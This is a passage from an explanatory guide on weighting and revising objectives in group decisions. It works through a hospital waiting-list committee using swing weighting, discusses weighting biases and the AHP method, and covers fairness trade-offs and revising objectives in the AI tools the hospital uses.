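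Rewording the objectives often solves the problem. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but, once she has one, cares much less about the other. Replacing both with "somewhere to exercise" removes the overlap. The committee could likewise replace staff hours with what the manager fears, such as patients missing care when nurses are busy. Some objectives, however, have to be multiplied instead of added. Health economists value a treatment by multiplying the years of life it adds by their quality, because quality doesn't matter if the treatment adds no years.

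### Setting weights by swings

Members cannot sensibly say whether emergency admissions matter more than fairness without knowing how many admissions and how many days are at stake. Morton calls it meaningless to ask how important each objective is, although people answer readily, and Oppla gives "economy or environment?" as an example of what not to ask. The Government Analysis Function warns that a safety objective can get a very high weight because safety sounds important, even when the safest and least safe options hardly differ in safety.

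Swing weighting asks about the changes that are actually possible. With one member of the committee it might go like this:

1. The chair describes an imaginary setting with the worst result in every column: 60 emergency admissions, a 30-day gap and 30 staff hours.
2. The member may improve one result to the best level in the table. She cuts emergency admissions from 60 to 40, and this change, or swing, gets 100 points.
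3. She chooses what to improve next. She would cut the gap from 30 days to 10, and then staff hours from 30 to 10.
4. The chair asks how much the second change is worth compared with the first. She settles on 60 points. By the same comparison, she gives staff hours 40.
5. The chair turns the points into a choice. Since 60 and 40 make 100, she should be equally happy with the first change alone or with the other two together. If she clearly prefers one, she adjusts her points.
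6. The chair divides each number by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

To check the weight a second way, the chair asks her what cut in emergency admissions would be just as good as closing the gap by 20 days. If she says a cut from 60 to 48, that is 12 out of a possible 20, or 60 points, which matches her first answer.

| Setting | Emergency admissions (weight 0.5) | Waiting gap (0.3) | Staff hours (0.2) | Total |
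|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.425 |

Setting A comes first. Only the differences between totals are meaningful, because a score of 0 means the worst result in the table, not no benefit at all. We can say that B is closer to A than to C, but not that A is 41% better than C.

The points also imply exchange rates between objectives. Her 100 points for 20 admissions come to 5 points each, and her 40 points for 20 staff hours come to 2 points each, so she is treating one emergency admission a year as worth two and a half staff hours a week. If that seems absurd to her, the points are wrong, and she would probably notice this much sooner than a mistake in the weights "0.5" and "0.2".

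### What the switching point is for

If another member gave the gap 90 points and left the rest unchanged, B would lead A by 0.61 to 0.52. Before dividing by the total, A has 120 points whatever the gap is worth, because it scores 0 on the gap, while B has 50 points plus the gap's points. They tie when the gap gets 70 points, and B wins above that. C stays behind B at every value.

The committee can use this switching point to decide what to argue about. Moving from A to B would shorten the gap by 20 days but add 10 emergency admissions a year and 10 staff hours a week. Members who would accept that exchange should give the gap more than 70 points, and members who would refuse it should give less. Staff hours need much less discussion because, with the gap at 60 points, A stays ahead if staff hours get between 20 and 110.

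Some of the argument should be about predictions. If B led to 48 emergency admissions instead of 50, it would score 0.6 in that column and tie with A, without anyone changing their weights. The tool's forecast could easily be wrong by two admissions. The straight-line scale also affects the result. If the emergency ward has beds for about 50 of these patients, getting down from 60 to 50 might bring 60% of the benefit of getting down to 40, which would also produce a tie. Morton checks this by asking people for the halfway point, the number of admissions at which they would feel that half of the improvement had happened.

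The Government Analysis Function would object to the staff hours column. It advises analysts to keep costs out of the weighted objectives and compare them with the total benefit afterwards. Without that column, B leads A by 110 points to 100, and the committee has to decide whether the extra benefit is worth ten more hours a week. British policy allows weighted models only for narrowing down a long list of public spending options, and requires a proper analysis of costs for the final comparison. That seems a good rule for money, but it is less clear for staff time, since an hour that a nurse spends on bookings may be taken from patient care.

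#### Averaging members' points

Suppose three members all give emergency admissions 100 points and staff hours 40, but give the gap 40, 60 and 110. The average for the gap is 70, so A and B tie. A chair who reported the tie would make the committee seem undecided, although two members support A and one supports B. The tie also depends on how the chair combines the points. If the chair first turns each member's points into weights and then averages the weights, A wins by 0.58 to 0.56.

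In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) make a related criticism of weighting research, showing that average weights across large groups do not describe individuals and tend towards equality. A committee of six does not need an average. The chair can show each member's ranking separately and ask the person at 110 and the person at 40 to explain what 20 days of waiting means to them.

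#### Counting one concern twice

The family doctor proposes a fourth objective, "fewer complaints from poor areas". It sounds reasonable, and members give it 40 points. The analyst has no forecast of complaints, so she scores each option on complaints as she did on the gap, assuming that people complain because they wait longer. A still has 120 points, but B rises from 110 to 150. Out of the new total of 240, B scores 0.625 and A scores 0.50.

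Nobody has changed their mind about how much the gap matters, yet it now counts for 100 points instead of 60. The committee could catch this with its earlier test for double-counting, because probably nobody would care about a fall in complaints alone. If someone says that complaints show whether people feel respected, respect may belong on the list, but then it needs its own measure.

### Mistakes people make with weights

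Swing weighting assumes that people respond to the size of the change. If the settings differed by only 5 days on the gap, a member who gave 60 points for 20 days should give 15. If she stuck to 60, each day would count for 12 points instead of 3. Fischer (1995) tested this in two experiments and found that people who rated the importance of objectives directly ignored the range altogether. With both methods tested in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), people adjusted their weights when the range changed, but by less than they should have.

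Shoppers make a similar mistake with real products. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of better and worse versions of several products. When a price rise widened the range of prices on offer, people bought more, which fits the theory that a given price difference looks smaller when the range is wider. By the study's estimate, the average participant would pay about 17% more after a seemingly irrelevant option was added. An extreme setting that nobody on the committee would choose might likewise make a 20-day gap look small.

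The layout of the list can also affect the weights. Splitting bias occurs when dividing an objective into parts changes its total weight, although the parts together should count for as much as the whole. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains this bias by supposing that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, study the same tendency towards equal weights as a separate bias.

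The waiting-list case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a member's considered weights would be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the member starts from equal weights and moves only halfway towards them. The analyst then splits the gap into two lines, one for joint operations and one for everything else, each with the same scores as before.

| | Gap on one line | Gap on two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on emergency admissions | 0.417 | 0.375 |
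| Total weight on the gap | 0.317 | 0.400 |
| Weight on staff hours | 0.267 | 0.225 |
| Total for A | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Total for B | 0.53 | 0.59 |

B wins only because of how the analyst laid out the page. But this example assumes a halfway adjustment, and real people are less regular. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* found in an experiment that dividing an objective could either raise or lower its weight. It suggests that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank objectives, and only partly how strongly they feel about each. If so, a committee can trust a member's ranking of the swings more than the numbers she assigns them, such as 60 or 40.

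It is hard to say how often these mistakes affect real decisions. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2000), in *There is Hope in Attribute Weighting*, were surprised to find no reports of them from practical applications. They believed the risk was real but people had ignored it. A committee could check for these mistakes by setting its weights under two layouts and comparing the results. If a member's total for the gap changes with its number of lines, she can decide which figure she meant.

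### Direct rating and the analytic hierarchy process

Direct rating is the quickest alternative. Each member marks every objective out of 100 for importance, which takes about a minute and needs no imaginary setting. It also makes the mistake that Fischer found more likely, because members aren't asked to consider how much could change. Analysts also use "direct rating" to mean scoring options on an objective that has no measure, such as marking each setting out of 100 for "respect". The Government Analysis Function accepts this for light work but says it mixes up how well an option performs with how much people like that performance. If a surgeon scores B at 80 for respect and a patient scores it at 30, nobody can tell whether they expect different results or want different things.

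The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, has members compare objectives two at a time. A member says, for example, whether emergency admissions are more important than the gap and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9 with verbal labels such as "moderately" and "strongly". After she has compared every pair, software calculates the weights. The calculation doesn't need all of these comparisons, but the extra ones expose contradictions. If she says that emergency admissions matter twice as much as the gap, and the gap twice as much as staff hours, then emergency admissions should matter four times as much as staff hours. If she says three times, the software can prompt her to reconsider.

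Many people find the verbal labels easier to use than points. But the usual questions are about importance, so they have the same fault as direct rating unless the chair describes the swings. Decision analysts have also criticised AHP because adding an option can reverse the order of two existing ones, although a later version can prevent this. The Government Analysis Function adds that results from pairwise methods can be harder to explain. Morton prefers MACBETH, which fits the additive model and also uses verbal judgements ("weak", "strong", "extreme"), but of how attractive each swing is.

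Swing weighting seems the best of these for a committee, mainly because its question is about changes that members can picture. Its numbers are still rough. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had people use five methods over the internet, including AHP, direct rating and swing weighting, on a decision they had described themselves. According to *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, a thesis from the same research programme, the methods produce different weights because people limit their answers to the numbers that each method suggests. Someone who thinks in round tens may write 60 when 70 would do as well. In the waiting-list case, that ten-point difference is all that separates a win for A from a tie, so the committee should not treat A's lead as settled.

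### Weighing objectives in a meeting

Groups often build such models at a decision conference. Cameron Peterson and his colleagues began this format in the late 1970s, and Lawrence Phillips and others at the London School of Economics developed it further. The people responsible for a decision meet for a day or more with an impartial facilitator, who builds the model on a screen as they talk. In Morton's version, each person first writes down a score privately, and the group then discusses the differences. Members can also send in scores beforehand, so the group can spend the meeting on the points where they disagree.

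The Government Analysis Function gives people at such a meeting different roles. Subject experts say how each option would perform and express no preferences in that role, while others supply the weights. One person may do both, as a surgeon on the hospital committee would have to, but the chair can ask her to say which she is doing. If she says that B will lead to 50 emergency admissions, she is making a forecast, which the patients have little reason to dispute unless they have better data. Her opinion counts no more than a patient's when she says that ten more admissions is too many, because that is a judgment about weights.

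Some of the guide's other advice suits civil servants better than a mixed committee. The guide tells facilitators to challenge views that seem to come from personal aspirations instead of the organisation's aims. A patient who says that lost sleep should count for more is speaking from personal experience, but that is why the hospital invited him. If members still can't agree, the guide suggests running the model with each set of weights. The hospital would then show that A ranks first under two members' weights and B under one member's.

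Oppla suggests asking an AI system to summarise people's stated preferences, point out inconsistencies and propose ways of grouping people, provided that those people confirm the result. It recommends doing the final calculation in mathematical software and says nobody should ask an AI which criteria matter most. A model could produce plausible weights for the hospital, but they would not reflect how much of one objective anyone on the committee would give up for another.

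#### Eight workshops with MuVAM

Lami and Todella (2026), in *Affordances of Decision-Support Software in Group Decision-Making*, studied what happens when software structures such a meeting. Their program, MuVAM (Multi-Values Appraisal Methodology), has four phases. In the first three, participants work together to map the decisions they face, then to list options and mark which are incompatible, and then to choose a few combinations and the criteria for judging them. In the last phase, each person works alone, weighting the criteria and comparing the options in pairs by AHP. The program shows individual and group results side by side and records who contributed what.

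Eight workshops took place in four European countries, with 9 to 30 students in each. Teams of three or four discussed real disputes about urban development. Many students liked the final phase because they could judge the options without the group watching. Some said the process gave everyone a voice. One thought the group would not have reached the same solution without the software, while another thought the result would have been much the same and that the software mainly helped to explain it.

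The complaints are at least as useful to a committee. A participant in the first workshop warned that people "may feel aggrieved when their opinion is repeatedly ignored by the group". Members weight the criteria privately only after the group has chosen which options and criteria to compare, so private weighting can't bring back an objective that the others dropped. Another participant said that "what influenced decisions was the passing of time, not the group". Several participants used pen and paper to think through ideas that did not fit the program's format.

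The evidence comes from participants' own reports and short surveys, and Lami helped develop the software. As Lami and Todella acknowledge, the students had little at stake, and no group worked on the same problem without the program. The study describes well how alternating between group and private work can feel, but it can't show that this leads to better decisions. The hospital committee could alternate in the same way and also let members reopen the list of objectives after they have seen their private results.

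### Trade-offs inside an AI model

The hospital's three settings all rely on a model that predicts which patients will get worse, and the model's developers had to make a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. A model can be accurate overall and still miss more cases among patients from poor areas. Developers can add a fairness condition, such as requiring the model to miss about the same share of cases in every area. This rules out some of the available models. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, explains that accuracy may then fall because the best remaining model can be no more accurate than the best model in the full set.

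Accuracy doesn't have to fall, though, because many models often have nearly the same accuracy but differ a lot in how they treat different groups. Developers should search among these first. If none is fair enough, they can compare the remaining models using the Pareto frontier, the curve of models that can't be made fairer without losing accuracy or more accurate without losing fairness. Three invented models show how a group could choose between points on the curve.

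| Model (invented) | Missed cases per 1,000 patients | Extra share of cases missed in poor areas |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 12 percentage points |
| Q | 22 | 5 percentage points |
| R | 30 | 2 percentage points |

Moving from P to Q adds two missed cases per 1,000 patients and removes more than half of the difference between areas. Moving from Q to R adds eight more missed cases and removes much less of the difference. If members set swing weights on the two columns, Q scores highest whenever the weight on the difference is between 0.22 and 0.73. People who disagree strongly about fairness could therefore still agree on Q, which a committee might never discover if it saw only the curve or only a recommendation.

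#### When the metrics conflict but the values don't

Fazelpour argues that a trade-off between two formal measures need not be a trade-off between the values behind them. Many writers on AI policy treat the curve as showing a conflict between accuracy and fairness themselves, so that society decides which value matters more and engineers pick the matching model. Fazelpour gives three reasons why this is often a mistake.

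First, the measures may be poor stand-ins for the values. One American health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but its model predicted spending on care. Spending was an especially unreliable sign of need for Black patients, for reasons that included injustice. A fairness condition would have made the model worse at predicting spending, which was not the health system's aim. A better measure of need could have improved both fairness and accuracy in identifying the patients who most needed care.

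Second, a model is usually only one part of a decision. A hospital's decisions may be more accurate when its doctors use a less accurate model that they understand, because they can tell when to overrule it.

Third, effects change over time. When an updated model is more accurate on average but fails in cases where its users had learned to trust it, the users and the model together can perform worse than before. If a bank tries to be fairer by accepting less accurate predictions so that it can lend more to a disadvantaged group, some borrowers will default, and their damaged credit records may widen the original gap.

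The first reason applies to the waiting-list case. Perhaps setting A has a 30-day gap because the tool has little data on patients who rarely see a doctor, and so underestimates their risk. Many of these patients live in poor areas. Better data about them could both shorten the gap and prevent emergency admissions. Before members argue over whether to give the gap 60 or 70 points, someone should ask the analyst why it is so large under A.

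Fazelpour says his approach often reveals new trade-offs, and he doesn't claim that every trade-off disappears on closer inspection. If the tool's data are already good and surgeons use it well, the hospital may still have to choose between fewer emergencies and a smaller gap. His argument is best taken as a reason to investigate before weighing objectives, since it doesn't settle what the committee should do if a conflict remains afterward.

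He also questions the value of precision. Organisations sometimes leave terms like "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people with different views can work together and use their discretion in individual cases. A committee that replaces "urgent" with exact weights gives this up. That may be worth doing when software will apply the rule to thousands of patients, because software has no discretion. If a surgeon reviews every case, a little vagueness may do less harm.

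### Objectives that members refuse to price

The family doctor may refuse to give the gap any points. In her view, the hospital owes its patients equal access, and asking how many staff hours that is worth already treats it as something to trade away. Other members may feel the same about emergency admissions once they see that the points equate each admission with two and a half hours of staff time a week.

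The usual reply, that the committee will make the trade-off anyway and points only make it visible, is true but doesn't fully answer her. If the committee chooses A over B, it accepts that patients from poor areas will wait 20 days longer relative to others, in return for fewer emergencies and a saving in staff time. But that one choice is consistent with many different weights, and it doesn't commit her to the same rate of exchange in every other case, as the additive model does. The model is also compensatory, meaning that a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. Someone who believes that no saving in staff time could justify a very unequal list has a view that cannot be represented in the model.

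A threshold is the simplest way to express a requirement that every option must meet. The committee sets a limit and uses weights only to compare the options that meet it. If no setting may have a gap of more than 20 days, A is excluded, and B beats C on the original points. The hospital can also explain a limit to patients much more easily than a weight of 0.3. But the result depends on exactly where the committee sets the limit. A limit of 29 days excludes A and a limit of 30 allows it, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. It therefore makes sense to choose the limit before seeing which options it removes, and to give a reason for it.

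Some "outranking" methods, which analysts developed for cases where one objective shouldn't make up for another, allow a veto, which prevents an option from counting as better than another if it is far worse on some objective. With a veto at 15 days, A could not outrank B, since its gap is 20 days longer. That doesn't make B better than A, so the committee might end up with no winner. These methods also give at most a ranking, and the Government Analysis Function notes that the result can't be compared with an estimate of cost.

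Strict priority puts the objectives in order and uses each one only to break ties on those above it. If emergency admissions come first, A wins. But A would also win if B had 41 emergency admissions and no gap, which few people on the committee would accept. Strict priority seems reasonable only when small differences on the first objective matter more than large differences on all the others.

People sometimes settle conflicts between objectives with a simple rule instead of weighing them. In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop they held on an app that advises people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease. A pharmacist, a children's nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD chose three factors for the app to consider: shortness of breath, lifestyle and whether the patient follows the treatment. For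 each factor, they decided which levels called for care at home, for medication or for contacting a professional the same day. They agreed that when the factors pointed to different advice, the app should give the most cautious advice, because they wanted to prevent illness and stay on the safe side.

Their rule is easy to explain and protects patients with one serious symptom that an average might hide. It also sends more people to the doctor. At an earlier workshop in the same project, a participant had objected that a patient "shouldn't be sent to the doctor for every cough". The three health workers also decided that staff shortages should not affect the advice, noting that shortages are uncommon in COPD care. Ziegfeld and colleagues think that the answers might change significantly if shortages became common. The rule seemed to involve no trade-off partly because the participants assumed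 that there would be enough doctors.

The hospital committee could combine these approaches by setting a limit on the gap, because the family doctor sees that as a duty, and weighting everything else. But a 20-day limit would make B win even though two of the three members who gave points prefer A. The members should therefore debate the limit at least as carefully as the weights, and the family doctor should say how many emergency admissions she would accept to keep the limit.

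## Revising objectives as the work goes on

Suppose the family doctor gives up her limit on the waiting gap in return for a higher weight on it. The committee settles on 100 points for emergency admissions, 90 for the gap and 40 for staff hours, so setting B scores 140 points and A scores 120. The members recommend B, and the hospital tests it for a month on copies of the real list, during which new facts and complaints come in. Some of these are good reasons to revise the objectives, but others are only reasons to correct the data.

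### What prompts a revision and what can change

The committee can add, drop or replace an objective. It can also change an objective's wording, measure or weight. Adding an objective takes the most work, because the new one needs a measure, a weight and a forecast for every option, and its weight reduces every other objective's share of the total.

| What happens | At the hospital | What the committee might change |
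|---|---|---|
| A new option appears | The analyst finds a setting that saves staff time but widens the gap | The weights, if the range of results has grown |
| An option has a surprising consequence | Under B, patients who need long operations fall months behind | The list of objectives, if it ignores these patients |
| An affected group speaks up | An interpreter says that patients who speak little English don't understand the letters with their dates | The wording, from "patients have a date" to "patients know their date" |
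| A measure parts from its objective | A new day clinic treats patients who get worse, so emergency admissions fall although just as many people deteriorate | The measure, by counting clinic visits as well |
| The AI's output seems wrong | The tool ranks a man who can't walk below a man with mild symptoms | Possibly nothing, until someone has checked the data |

The day clinic shows how a measure can fail without anyone cheating. According to Goodhart's law, a measure can also stop being a good one when people make it a target. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, describes a related failure in Montréal, where residents judged AI-generated pictures of public spaces. Requests for a safe street can produce pictures with police or guards, which may not look safe to people whom the police treat worse than others.

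When an output seems wrong, it helps to identify the kind of mistake. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) separates failures of ability and bad estimates from cases where a system pursues the wrong objective for the situation. If the record of the man who can't walk lacks his latest scan, someone should correct the record. If his pain score comes from a questionnaire he filled in a year ago, the committee should review how it measures pain. If all the data are right and he ranks low because the committee gave pain no weight, the members have to reconsider their objectives. The paper also distinguishes preferences that a system may trade off from constraints that no other benefit should outweigh. Moving an objective between these groups, as the family doctor did when she gave up her limit, is a bigger change than adjusting a weight, and the committee should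 record it as one.

People's inability to answer a question can also prompt a revision. In one evaluation in Montréal, residents made 2,100 comparisons between pairs of pictures and chose "neutral" in 1,100 of them. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral answers as a reason to review the question, because the pictures may lack context people need or the criterion may not work for ranking them. If half the committee can't say which of two patients is more urgent, another vote will not help much. The members probably need more information about the patients or a clearer definition of "urgent".

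### How a fourth option changes the winner

The analyst's new setting, D, would lead to 45 emergency admissions a year, a waiting gap of 50 days and 15 staff hours a week. She adds D to the table and recalculates without changing anyone's points, and A now ranks above B.

| Setting (invented) | Without D, gap at 90 points | With D, gap at 90 points | With D, gap at 180 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 165 | 210 |
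| B | 140 | 140 | 230 |
| C | 107.5 | 118.75 | 197.5 |
| D | | 105 | 105 |

The worst gap in the table has gone from 30 days to 50, although nobody has changed their mind and the forecasts for A and B are the same as before. The 90 points now cover a range of 40 days instead of 20, so each day counts for 2.25 points instead of 4.5. A used to have the worst gap and scored nothing for it, but it is now halfway between best and worst and gets 45 points. B still gets the full 90.

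The change is easier to notice as an exchange rate between days and admissions. Under the original points, shortening the gap by ten days was worth nine emergency admissions a year, but after the analyst adds D, it is worth four and a half. Restoring the old rate means giving the gap 180 points, and B then leads A by 20 points, as before.

A member may object that the days between 30 and 50 matter more than the earlier ones, because a gap that long would be a scandal. This is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the choice between A and B. Suppose she gives 150 points for reducing the gap from 50 days to 30 and 90 for reducing it from 30 to 10. A then has 270 points and B has 290, so B still leads by 20. The group could instead keep the original scale and let D score below zero on the gap. D then gets −90 points for its gap and a total of 15, and the other totals don't change.

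Before the analyst changes the weight to 180, the chair should ask the members whether they would still accept nine more emergency admissions to shorten the gap by ten days. Most will probably say yes. But a member who sees from D how much staff time a longer gap could save may decide that she had overvalued the gap. If she would now accept only four or five admissions, she has changed her trade-off, and 90 points is about right for her. Because a weight of 90 can result from either a real change of mind or a failure to update the weight, the committee needs to write down which one it was.

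#### An entry in the revision log

Mushkani offers templates that a city could use for this purpose. One is a register of criteria with a version number, the body that adopted it and the date of the next review. Another is a log of disagreements, which lists the positions people took, the evidence they cited and what they failed to resolve. A combined entry for option D might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
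|---|---|
| Version | 5, replacing version 4 |
| Prompt | The analyst added setting D, which has a gap of 50 days |
| Change | Weight on the waiting gap raised from 90 points to 180; objective, wording and measure unchanged |
| Reason | The points now cover 40 days instead of 20. All six members confirmed that ten days of the gap are still worth nine emergency admissions |
| Effect | B leads A by 230 to 210. Without the change, A would have led B by 165 to 140 |
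| Proposed by | The analyst, without a suggestion from the AI tool |
| Disagreement | The manager accepts the new weight but wants to know how D saves so much staff time |
| Sent to the tool | New weight entered, test cases run before and after |
| Next review | In six months, or sooner if a new option has a gap outside 10 to 50 days |

The "Effect" field matters most to an outsider because it shows that the revision decided the winner. Anyone who suspects that the committee wanted B all along can then examine that revision, but would still have to judge whether the logged reason for it is a good one.

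### What makes people reconsider

Some groups can't revise their objectives because they never stated any. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Microsoft Research, analysed 12 real meetings at a global technology company. Most had some kind of agenda, but only four had clearly stated goals. In three, the goals became clear only during the conversation, and in seven, new topics changed the conversation's direction. Junior staff sometimes noticed that a meeting had strayed but felt it was not their place to say so.

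The researchers then showed 15 employees recordings of their own meetings with two kinds of AI assistance. A passive display listed the topics and goals that GPT-4 inferred from the transcript and drew coloured bands between them. An active version interrupted with a question if nobody had set a clear goal in the first five minutes or if the discussion seemed to drift. Participants could vote for the group to stop and reflect, agree but carry on, or say the meeting was on track.

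The active questions made people think about goals for themselves. Thirteen of the 15 participants responded by asking what the meeting was trying to achieve. With the passive display, ten began by interpreting the AI's list of goals instead, and six accepted goals as accurate but later found them partly wrong. The display did help some people notice unplanned goals that had emerged, but six participants said it was easy to ignore. Four found the active questions intrusive, and five felt pressed to answer them. Some questions arrived just after the group had settled the matter.

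The participants, most of whom work in research, were reacting to short clips and didn't have to deal with an interruption in a live meeting, so the study can't show whether either design leads to better goals. It also points to a problem for groups that want to keep their objectives open, because a system that looks for drift from the stated goal will tend to treat a useful revision as a distraction. If a carer starts talking about lost pay while the committee is discussing emergency admissions, the system might flag her as off topic. Participants worried about this kind of exposure, and several wanted to see such messages privately. A better question would be whether the new topic belongs on the list of objectives. The chair could ask it at a fixed point, perhaps two thirds of the way through the meeting, as one participant suggested.

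#### Building a model of past decisions

People can also reconsider their aims when they see how those aims would affect particular cases. *Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with nine students and seven faculty members at an American university, who discussed admissions to a master's programme. The two groups met separately, in online sessions of two to two and a half hours. The researchers had data on 2,207 past applicants, with 18 features such as grades, test scores and work experience.

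Participants first looked at a simple model that predicted past decisions from all 18 features. Each then chose the features they thought should count. The group argued about the differences and settled on a shared set. The software trained a model on each person's choices and another on the group's. Finally, participants compared the models' decisions with those of past committees, overall and for individual applicants, whose names the researchers had removed.

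Several people changed their minds, in different ways. One student valued awards in the abstract but decided they were "completely irrelevant" when she looked at actual applicants, which looks like a real change in what she wanted to reward. Another student had left out whether applicants were the first in their family to attend college. After seeing that the group's model did not penalise those applicants, she said she would have included it. She seems to have learned a fact about the model and kept the same aim. A faculty member moved furthest, from how to assess applicants to "how can we decolonize admissions?", a different problem that no choice of features could solve.

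Students and faculty in the exercise also disagreed about which mistakes were worse. Nearly all the students preferred a model that admitted more of the people whom past committees had rejected, because it gave people a chance. Faculty worried more about admitting students who would then fail. The groups met separately, so they never had to settle this, but a hospital committee that includes both surgeons and patients would have to.

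Zhang and colleagues report what participants said during and after the sessions, but did not compare them with a group that discussed admissions without models, so some of these changes might have come from discussion alone. The data also left out essays and recommendation letters, which may explain decisions that looked odd. More openness also hurt at least one participant, a faculty member whose colleague defended a test she thought unfair to Indigenous applicants. She said so only in private afterwards.

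The hospital could build a similar model of how its planners ordered patients last year. If patients who phoned frequently were scheduled sooner, as happened in the Dutch hospital, the model might give phone calls a positive weight. The committee would then have to decide whether it wanted phone calls to count, which is a much more specific question than what "fair" means.

#### When a criterion changes its meaning

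A group can also revise an objective while its wording stays the same. In Street Review, another part of the Montréal work, interviews with 28 residents produced more than 600 descriptions of what makes a street inclusive or exclusionary. The researchers grouped these under accessibility, aesthetics, practicality and inclusivity. In three focus groups, 12 people rated photographs of streets individually, then discussed them and agreed on a group rating. Mushkani reports that "in several cases" discussion led participants to interpret a criterion differently, notice other details in a picture or change an earlier rating. The group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones.

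The size of the effect is unclear because he gives no count, and people may change their rating of a photograph on a second look even without discussion. It still seems sensible for a group to keep its ratings from both before and after the discussion, since they may measure different things. If the hospital committee decides that "serious harm" includes lost sleep, its old harm scores no longer measure the objective, and the members have to score the earlier patients again before comparing them with new ones.

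### Trying out a change before adopting it

The awards example suggests that people need to see the effects of an objective before they commit to it. But a hospital can't change its real waiting list every time a committee member has an idea. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) propose a design pattern for this problem called "branch and compare goals". It borrows from programmers, who try out changes on a copy of their code.

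1. The group starts from the goal that it has authorised and that the AI system is using.
2. It creates one or more branches, each with a different goal or priority.
3. The system simulates what would happen under each goal, while the real system continues unchanged.
4. The group compares the results and records its reasons for keeping or revising the goal. It may reject every branch.
5. Whoever has the authority approves a revision. After checks against any constraints that apply, the system adopts it.

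In their worked example, a community is choosing between energy projects. Participants at first want as much energy as possible, then explore a branch that gives more weight to preserving land. Both branches use the same forecasting model and assumptions, so people can tell the effect of a change in priorities from the effect of a change in predictions. If a participant tells a chatbot that she now cares more about land, that alone does not change the project.

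For the hospital, one branch could count pain that prevents sleep and another could leave it out. Both would order last year's patients using the same forecasts, and the committee would see which patients change position. Zhu and colleagues mention one software tool that can restart an AI agent from a saved point along a different path, but they note that doing so may repeat actions outside the system. The branches therefore need to be separate from each other and unable to take real actions, such as sending appointment letters.

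Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that branches take time to build, delay urgent changes and may steer people through the choice of alternatives. If the analyst prepares a branch that prioritises pain relief but none that prioritises carers, the members may never think about carers. The cases are hypothetical, and nobody has measured whether people reason better with branches. A committee of six might need only two copies of a spreadsheet, and Zhu and colleagues also concede that existing planning software with saved versions and an approval step may do the same job as branches.

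### Passing a revision to the AI system

Once the committee has adopted a revision, someone has to translate it into a change to the system. For a language model that summarises patients' comments, this usually means changing an instruction, such as "list lost pay separately from distress". It may mean changing a weight in a tool that scores options, or a threshold in a tool that flags patients.

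Thresholds are easy to overlook because they look technical. Suppose the hospital's tool flags a patient for an early review when the predicted chance of an emergency admission is high enough. If the committee thinks that missing a patient who deteriorates is nine times as bad as an unnecessary review, the tool should flag everyone whose risk is above 10%:

```
threshold = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10
```

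If the members later decide that a missed case is only four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. The students and faculty in the admissions study disagreed about how bad each of two kinds of mistake was, so they would have wanted different thresholds from the same model. Google's What-If Tool, which Zhu and colleagues give as an example, lets people change how much worse one mistake is than the other and compare the resulting thresholds.

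The committee should then check that the system reflects its revised objectives. It can keep a file of perhaps 30 test patients, some real and some invented, including the man with the bad hip and the woman whose condition may worsen. Before anyone changes the system, the members write down which patients should move up or down and which should stay where they are. The analyst runs the cases before and after the change and compares the results with these predictions. For option D, the analyst checks that adding it and adjusting the weight leaves the order of A, B and C the same.

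After a group revises an objective, checking the patients whose results should stay the same is as important as checking those whose results should change. Dutta and colleagues describe how GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, changed one feature of a program as requested but broke another that the request hadn't mentioned. Newer models are much more reliable, but a changed instruction can still have side effects, and a test that covers only the intended change would miss them.

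People judging the results should be able to answer "no difference". In the Montréal evaluation, Mushkani compared pictures from an image generator before and after training on residents' preferences. Residents preferred the new version 700 times and the old one 300 times, a 70% success rate if neutral answers are excluded. When neutral answers are counted, residents preferred the new version in only a third of the comparisons.

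If the tests or the first weeks of use go badly, the hospital must be able to return to the earlier version. Mushkani's template for this situation covers which version to restore, which decisions to correct and what the group must redo before it tries again. Correcting decisions is the hard part for a hospital, because restoring a weight does not give a patient back an operation date that went to someone else.

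### Objectives that the system learns from choices

So far the committee has told the tool what it wants, but a system can also infer objectives from people's choices. HAI-Co², Dutta and colleagues' framework in which an expert and an AI compare drafts, does this and also learns from the expert's edits and comments. Its utility function resembles the reward function of the fixed-reward model but has a time index, because the expert and the system may both change what they are looking for as they work.

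A few questions can show roughly how much an objective matters to a member without her having to name a number. In the original three settings, emergency admissions are worth 100 points and staff hours 40. If she prefers B to A, the gap must be worth more than 70 points to her. The system then generates a worse version of B, with a gap of 20 days instead of 10, and she prefers A to that. The gap must therefore be worth less than 140 points. A third question could narrow the range further.

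Suppose that a month later she chooses A over B. A system that assumes fixed preferences would treat one of her answers as a mistake. HAI-Co² allows that she may have changed her mind, but it can't tell from her answer alone, so it should ask her. Otherwise it may adjust the weight a little after every answer, and the committee could end up with different objectives without having decided to revise them.

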